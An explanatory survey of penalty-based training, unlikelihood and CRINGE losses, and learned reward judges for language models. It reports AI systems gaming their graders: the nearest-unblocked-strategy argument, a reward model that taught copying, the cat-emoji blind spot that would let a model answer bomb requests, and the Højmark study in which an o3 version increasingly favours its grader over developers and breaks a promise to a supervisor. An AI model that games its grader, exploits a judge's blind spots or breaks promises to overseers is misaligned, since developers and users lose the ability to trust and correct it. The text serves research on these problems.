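Developers can release a model, collect its failures and add a penalty for each new kind, rather than writing every penalty in advance. Eshra and colleagues suggest a loop of this sort but did not try it. The failures that their search finds would become training data, and the developer would then measure whether those failures had become rarer.

An argument from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, suggests that this loop of adding penalties may never end. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a system that ranks option X highest. Its designers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything like X. The system may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. For example, if designers tell a system to make people happy and then forbid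 it to give them heroin, it may well look for another drug with much the same effect.

The argument holds only if the system searches for whatever scores best and has too wide a range of options for the designers to check. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because there are only eight other squares and none is equivalent to the centre. The system must also lack a full account of what its designers value, since otherwise they could tell it to avoid bad options.

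A reader's comment on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back from battle as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships for this, so that a damaged ship could swap places with a fresh one. From 1982, the tournament's directors made these swaps slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. Under one new rule, a fleet did best to sink its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

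Unlikelihood training meets these conditions only in part. Repetition in a likelihood-trained model serves no goal, so penalising it does not start a search for a substitute. The penalty moves probability to whatever was already likely. Sometimes that is similar text, as when He and Glass penalised "I think that's a good idea" and got an equally empty sentence of agreement. But in their test on malicious replies, close variants of the penalised replies became rarer, although the argument implies they should become more common. The argument applies better to beam search, which is a search for the highest-scoring text, and better still to reinforcement learning, where training itself is a search for whatever earns a reward.

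#### Learning from the patches

He and Glass's result also counts against the first premise, because the penalty affected replies that its rule did not mark. Even penalising a random tenth of the generated tokens reduced repetition considerably, although those tokens were chosen without regard to repetition.

The forum post gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. After its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and after a rule against breaking blue vases, it breaks a red one. The post proposes treating these rules as examples from which the robot can work out that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, because it has to hold in every room and every kind of light. A commenter adds that neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two concepts that fit their examples, and "vase" is simpler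 than "vase, unless it is blue".

Another commenter replies that this helps only when the simpler concept is the right one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that it should get the button pressed by any means. He and Glass's trouble with the end-of-sentence token was a milder version of this problem. The token was the most obvious thing the penalised replies had in common, but it had nothing to do with what was wrong with them.

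A longer and more varied list makes such accidents less likely, because its examples share fewer irrelevant features. This is a better reason to extend a list than the hope of completing it. He and Glass's results with paraphrases fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that penalising insults, loops and copying together would teach a model to avoid a fault as different as a false medical claim.

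### Whether other training has the same limit

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. The human text used in likelihood training does not contain every good sentence, yet models trained on it write good sentences that nobody has written before. If models can generalise from an incomplete set of good examples, unlikelihood training should not need a complete list of bad ones.

The objection is right that incompleteness alone doesn't decide the matter, but the two kinds of example leave different gaps. When a model with GPT-2's vocabulary trains on 100 tokens of human text, training lowers the logits of the 50,256 tokens that did not come next at each position. That makes about five million reductions, including for wrong tokens that nobody has thought of as faults. Most are tiny, because each reduction is proportional to the token's probability. The sequence-level penalty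 on a 100-token continuation lowers the logit of at most one token per position, or 100 in all, and raises the logits of everything else. If a developer forgets to list a fault, likelihood training still works against it wherever the human text contains a better alternative, whereas the penalty may make it slightly more likely.

Penalties therefore depend on other training to supply what they leave out, and successful uses of the loss have nearly always kept some likelihood training or another source of good examples. A reward model learns to score text from a set of human judgements that is also finite, so it can escape the coverage argument only if it generalises better than a hand-written rule.

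## Replacing the list with a learned judge

People can usually recognise bad text when they read it, even if they could not have listed its faults in advance. The obvious way around an incomplete list of penalties is to collect people's judgements, train a network to predict them, and use it in place of the hand-written rules. Some methods keep a rule and only change how training uses it. Others replace the rules with a classifier or a full model of human preferences.

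### Scoring a whole text

Unlikelihood training has to know which tokens to penalise. Lagutin and colleagues argue that this is difficult for faults such as toxicity, where a developer may have only a classifier that scores whole texts. Their method, implicit unlikelihood training, adds policy-gradient updates, a form of reinforcement learning that needs nothing but a score. They tried it on repetition, with the score

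R = 1 − seq-rep-4

In a policy-gradient update, the model continues a batch of prefixes by greedy search. The program scores each continuation and subtracts the batch's average score, which gives a number Ψ. A continuation of T tokens then contributes this to the loss:

−Ψ · (1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ)

If three continuations score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.7 and the values of Ψ are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5. Training raises the probability of every token in the first two and lowers it for every token in the third, including those before the loop began.

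The table shows the share of four-token strings that are duplicates for a small GPT-2. All three versions were also trained on human text with the likelihood loss.

| Added updates | Greedy search | Top-k sampling, k = 3 | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 19.44 |
| Policy gradient | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 19.41 |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 19.18 |

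Under greedy search, the results varied too much between runs to separate the first two methods. With sampling, the policy gradient alone left about twice as much repetition. The combination did best, and at other settings it reduced repetition to 0.5%, about the human level. The two losses may complement each other because the policy gradient acts through log p, which barely changes the probabilities of near-certain tokens once the model is repeating text in a loop.

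Some variants failed. PPO made perplexity unstable, and scoring each token separately worked less well than one score for the whole continuation.

The score in these experiments still came from a hand-written rule, so the coverage argument fully applies. But a policy-gradient update works the same way whatever produces the score.

### Letting a classifier mark the text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the unlikelihood loss but replaced the list with a program that scored every sentence or line of the training text. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of the scored text. Only the toxicity task used a fully learned judge, a classifier called Detoxify that was trained on labelled online comments. The personal data task combined patterns for things like phone numbers with a network that recognises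 names, and the Python task used an ordinary style checker.

If R(s) is the score of a sentence s and t is a threshold, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(s) over sentences with R(s) > t − α · Σ log(1 − p(x)) over every token x in the other sentences

They compared this with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops documents with a low average score. Conditional training keeps all the text but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and the finished model writes after a "good" marker. The other two methods keep the likelihood loss but give more weight to text with higher scores. One of them first subtracts the model's predicted score from the actual score.

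Conditional training gave the best compromise overall. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 under plain likelihood training. The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little about personal data or code style.

The contrast was sharper when InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote prompts to provoke bad output, using the most successful prompts of each round as examples for the next. After ten rounds, the unlikelihood model was the most robust by a wide margin on toxicity and the least robust of all the feedback-trained models on personal data. Its resistance on toxicity came with a loss of ability on other tasks. It was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of understanding, and it scored lowest of all on programming problems.

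One possible reason for the uneven results is that the loss penalises every token in a marked sentence. A toxic sentence often contains words that are rare elsewhere, but a sentence with a phone number consists mostly of ordinary words. The digits are hard to predict, so each has a low probability, and the unlikelihood loss barely affects improbable tokens. Conditional training avoids the problem by teaching the model which sentences follow which marker, without lowering the probability of any sentence outright.

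Korbak and colleagues scored the finished models with the same programs that had marked the training text. A toxic sentence that Detoxify misses would therefore have counted as harmless in both the training and the results.

### Learning from labelled bad replies

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, changed the loss as well as the source of the marks. Jiang and colleagues' contrastive loss needs a correct token to compare with each bad one, and a reply that somebody has labelled as bad doesn't come with one. CRINGE takes a substitute from the model itself. At each position in a bad reply, the program looks at the model's k most probable tokens other than the bad one and draws one at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If a⁻ is the logit of the bad token and a⁺ that of the substitute, the loss is

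L = log(1 + e^(a⁻ − a⁺))

This is Jiang and colleagues' loss for a single pair of tokens, so it raises the substitute's score as much as it lowers the bad token's. The substitute isn't guaranteed to be good. In the earlier four-token example, where the listed bad token has a probability of 0.60, the most likely alternatives are the correct token (0.20) and an unlisted bad one (0.15). With k = 2, the program would raise the correct token 57% of the time and the other bad token 43% of the time. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to produce reasonable alternatives.

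The full method repeats the training. The model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. In the table, a classifier judges replies to toxic prompts and in conversations that invite contradictions. All the models started from a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters.

| Method | Safe replies | Replies without a contradiction |
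|---|---|---|
| No negative examples | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Classifier picks the best of several replies | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The unlikelihood model did not get extra rounds of self-written examples, so the fair comparison is with CRINGE after a single round. CRINGE still beat it by about eight points on safety and three on contradiction. In ordinary conversation, CRINGE's replies overlapped with human ones about as much as the unlikelihood model's did.

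The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence because the same classifier was used to label the new safety examples and to score the final replies. CRINGE also scored better on Perspective, a separate toxicity scorer, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of one classifier. But safe replies can still be poor. After one obscene prompt, the CRINGE model said it was sorry the user felt that way, then said, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

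### Reward models

Toxicity and contradiction are still named faults, each with its own classifier. A reward model is more ambitious, because people tell it only which of several texts they prefer. In the usual version, the network gives two texts a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), and the probability that a person prefers a is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

A score of 2 against 1, for example, means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

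r(x) − β · log( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

where p_ref is the original model's probability and β sets the price of moving away from it. The second term is there for a reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a model that could move further from the original earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers saw four samples at a time and picked the best. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue stories in a positive tone or with more physical description. Labellers preferred its text to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% of the time for description. The comparison did not include unlikelihood training, which would help little here because penalising a list of tokens doesn't make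 writing vivid.

Summaries took 60,000 choices and came out differently. The table gives results for news articles.

| Summaries from | Sentences not found in the article | Accurate summaries, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 6 |
| Training on human summaries | 83.6% | 19 |
| Reward model | 2.5% | 29 |
| Human summaries, then reward model | 69.6% | 20 |
| People | 96.7% | – |

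The model trained with the reward model alone had learned to copy sentences from the source text, skipping greetings and other empty openings. OpenAI had asked the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are accurate and quick to check. The labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person, though OpenAI's researchers disagreed with them.

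A better network would not have fixed this, because the reward model had learned the labellers' choices correctly. A rule against copied strings, like Li and colleagues' copying penalty, would have caught the fault immediately if someone had thought to include it.

### A reward model for folk tunes

Gwern's attempt to improve computer-written Irish tunes shows how much can go wrong on a smaller scale. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he says he had expected a reward model to learn easily to penalise repetition, such as the same token 20 times in a row.

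Over three months and about 23 rounds of training and rating, Gwern spent more than 40 hours judging 7,429 pairs of tunes (a slight overcount, since each tie counts twice). Reinforcement learning still kept collapsing into tunes made of one or two endlessly repeated notes, at first within about 3,000 steps and later after as many as 9,000. The reward model seemed unable to learn that exact repetition is bad, so Gwern compiled the blacklist of musical snippets, which automatically marked tunes containing them as losers. The learned judge therefore still depended on a list, and the collapses continued anyway. A larger penalty for departing from the original model changed how they unfolded but did not prevent them.

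Gwern stopped the last run before it could collapse and compared its tunes with the original model's, without knowing which was which. The new tunes seemed less repetitive, but Gwern preferred them in only 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, though the essay gives 46%). Two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided about 11% of the time, so the new model was not clearly worse, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

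Gwern suggests that OpenAI succeeded with fewer choices because its labellers compared continuations of the same opening, which differ in fewer ways than two unrelated tunes, so each choice carried more information. Gwern also doubted the automatic ratings, which made up about 70% of the 25,508 ratings. Many were for tunes with invalid notation, so the reward model may have learned to detect broken notation instead of dull music. The trial used a single rater and a small model, so it is weak evidence of how well reward models can work.

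### Whether a judge escapes the coverage argument

A learned judge scores every text, and nobody has to describe the faults beforehand. But it can still score unfamiliar text wrongly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which its co-author Lukas summarises in a forum post, proves theorems about this problem.

Suppose a judge's scores differ from the true scores by ε on average over its training data, as a fraction of the full range of scores. A model then trains until it gets the highest possible score from the judge. Its regret is how far its true score falls below the best possible one, on a scale from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst. The training data count as safe if every judge with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below a chosen limit.

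According to the first theorem, training data that give every possible text some probability are safe once ε is small enough. But the bound on ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest text. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 GPT-2 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The average error would have to be smaller than that, which no developer could achieve or even measure.

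The results are negative at realistic error levels. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose judge has learned to penalise instructions for building a bomb, but whose training data contains hardly any such instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose answers in this style make up one in 100,000 of the judge's training examples, and the developer accepts an average error of one in 1,000. The judge could give all these answers the highest score, and its average error would rise by at most one in 100,000. A model that maximises the score could then answer every dangerous request in this style.

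Adding examples of one harmful style to the judge's training set only helps with that style. If the judge's error is ε and there are 1/ε harmful styles with no texts in common, at least one style makes up a share of ε or less of any training set, since the shares can't add up to more than 1. With an error of one in 1,000, a thousand styles are enough to make every training set unsafe. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original model doesn't restore the guarantee. The judge's training examples come from the original model, so if that model seldom writes the bad answers, few of them appear in the training set.

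These worst-case results prove that a judge with a good average score could have a disastrous blind spot. They don't prove that ordinary training would produce one, and neural networks usually do better than the worst case. The results support the weaker form of the coverage argument, that no finite set of examples gives assurance, and extend it from lists to judges.

#### Why optimisation makes errors worse

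A gap in a list and an error in a judge have different consequences. Text that no penalty marks keeps roughly its old probability. Reinforcement learning actively increases the probability of text that the judge overrates. If training reaches the exact maximum of the objective above, the new probability of a text is proportional to

p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Suppose a bad text has a probability of one in a million under the original model. If the judge scores it 10β higher than everything else, its probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 2%.

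A bug at OpenAI showed how thoroughly training can fit a model to a score. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the term that keeps the model close to the original. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

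A developer can instead use a judge only to choose among finished replies, without training the model on the judge's scores. The model then can't adapt to the judge, but this method achieves less. In the CRINGE comparison, it raised the share of safe replies to 74.6%, well below the methods that trained the model.

### Searching for rare bad text

Even with a perfect judge, ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with rare faults. It directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model happens to write it, and a model that is improving writes fewer and fewer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to look for what remains. It learns to write text x with a probability close to

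σ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−b · r(x))

where p is the main model's current probability and b is a setting. With b = 1, a text that scores 7 points lower than another gets about 1,100 times as much extra weight. The factor p(x) keeps the search on text that the main model might really produce, and the target changes as that model learns.

Each training step combines ordinary reinforcement learning with an update that lowers the model's log-probability for the bad texts found this way. This suits targets that are rare by design.

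In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a completion containing a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced it quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it, to a much lower final level, with nearly the same average reward. (The judge in training was a toxicity classifier, but the measure of success was a hand-written list of bad words.)

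They also tried the method on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. At the same average performance, it produced less text that scored very low than standard training did. It also made an automated attack succeed less often, though they tested the attack on only ten prompts. The method needs about twice as many samples per update, and it did worse than standard training when the main model was still far from fully trained. They have not tested it on large models.

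This helps with one part of the coverage argument, the rare failures that eventually turn up in a large number of samples, but not with failures that the judge can't recognise. If the judge gives a harmful answer a high score, training doesn't push the second model to find it. In the larger tests, an output counted as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 or −7. Zhao and colleagues chose these thresholds by reading samples. They set them low enough to exclude mere nonsense, knowing that they would also miss some undesirable text.

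### Learning what the grader rewards

Even when the judge makes no mistakes in training, a model may learn to do whatever its grading program rewards rather than what its developers intended. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the rewards match the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two cases apart.

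They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards one style of Python code and that users or the developer prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what is rewarded, never how a model behaves. Both copies then write code. If f is a style and R is how often it appears, the measure is

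R(grader prefers f, developer opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, developer prefers it)

A positive number means the model favours the grader. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. As a check, Højmark and colleagues built models that favoured a known party, and the method identified that party in most cases. It did worst with a model built to favour users.

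They applied it to four stages of one training run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less when those three conflicted with one another. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others.

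In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the 9% is more striking. The model became honest when the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify records showed a similar pattern.

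Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the style its grader prefers. On one test, the average shift was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests.

The problem comes from optimising hard against any grader that a model can learn about, whether that grader is a learned judge or a program that runs tests. Much of this kind of training relies on such programs, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. The problem limits what a better judge could achieve, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader can earn full marks from a flawless judge and still behave differently where it expects no grading, or grading by other standards. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training examples may not reveal this, because models with and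 without that aim both score well on them.

### Lists and judges compared

When a program can recognise a fault, a list takes much less work than a learned judge because it needs no labellers. OpenAI used between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices per task to train a reward model, and searching for rare bad text requires training a second model. The difference is smaller when a suitable classifier, such as Detoxify, already exists, or when several training runs can share the same scores.

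A rule is also easier to inspect and repair. The full-stop rule ruined Gwern's early music runs, but once Gwern found it, removing it took only a small code change. The reward model had no such line to change, and Gwern finished the project without knowing whether the fault lay in the number of ratings, the training settings or the automatic ratings. Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 versions of each stage of o3 to measure how it responded to beliefs about its grader.

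For known faults, the choice between a rule and a classifier depends on whether anyone can define the fault. Simple rules detect repetition, which Gwern's reward model missed, and copying, which OpenAI's encouraged. No simple rule finds contradictions or most insults, so classifiers are clearly better for those. Rules and classifiers also work well as checks on each other, since a model that has adapted to a classifier's mistakes has not necessarily adapted to those of a word list.

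A learned judge is attractive mainly because it might handle faults nobody foresaw, but there is little evidence that it does. Adolphs and colleagues come closest to testing this. They used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad, for any reason, and measured how closely new replies matched human ones using F1, a score based on word overlap.

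| Training | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback training | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 18.0 | 17.8 |

Training on general feedback helped on both familiar and new topics, and the unlikelihood loss did as well as CRINGE on new ones. The extra round, in which a classifier labelled the model's own replies, improved the score on familiar topics but lowered it on new ones. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting. The differences are small, and new topics are not the same as new kinds of fault, but the classifier did not help on new topics, the only place where it had to go beyond its examples.
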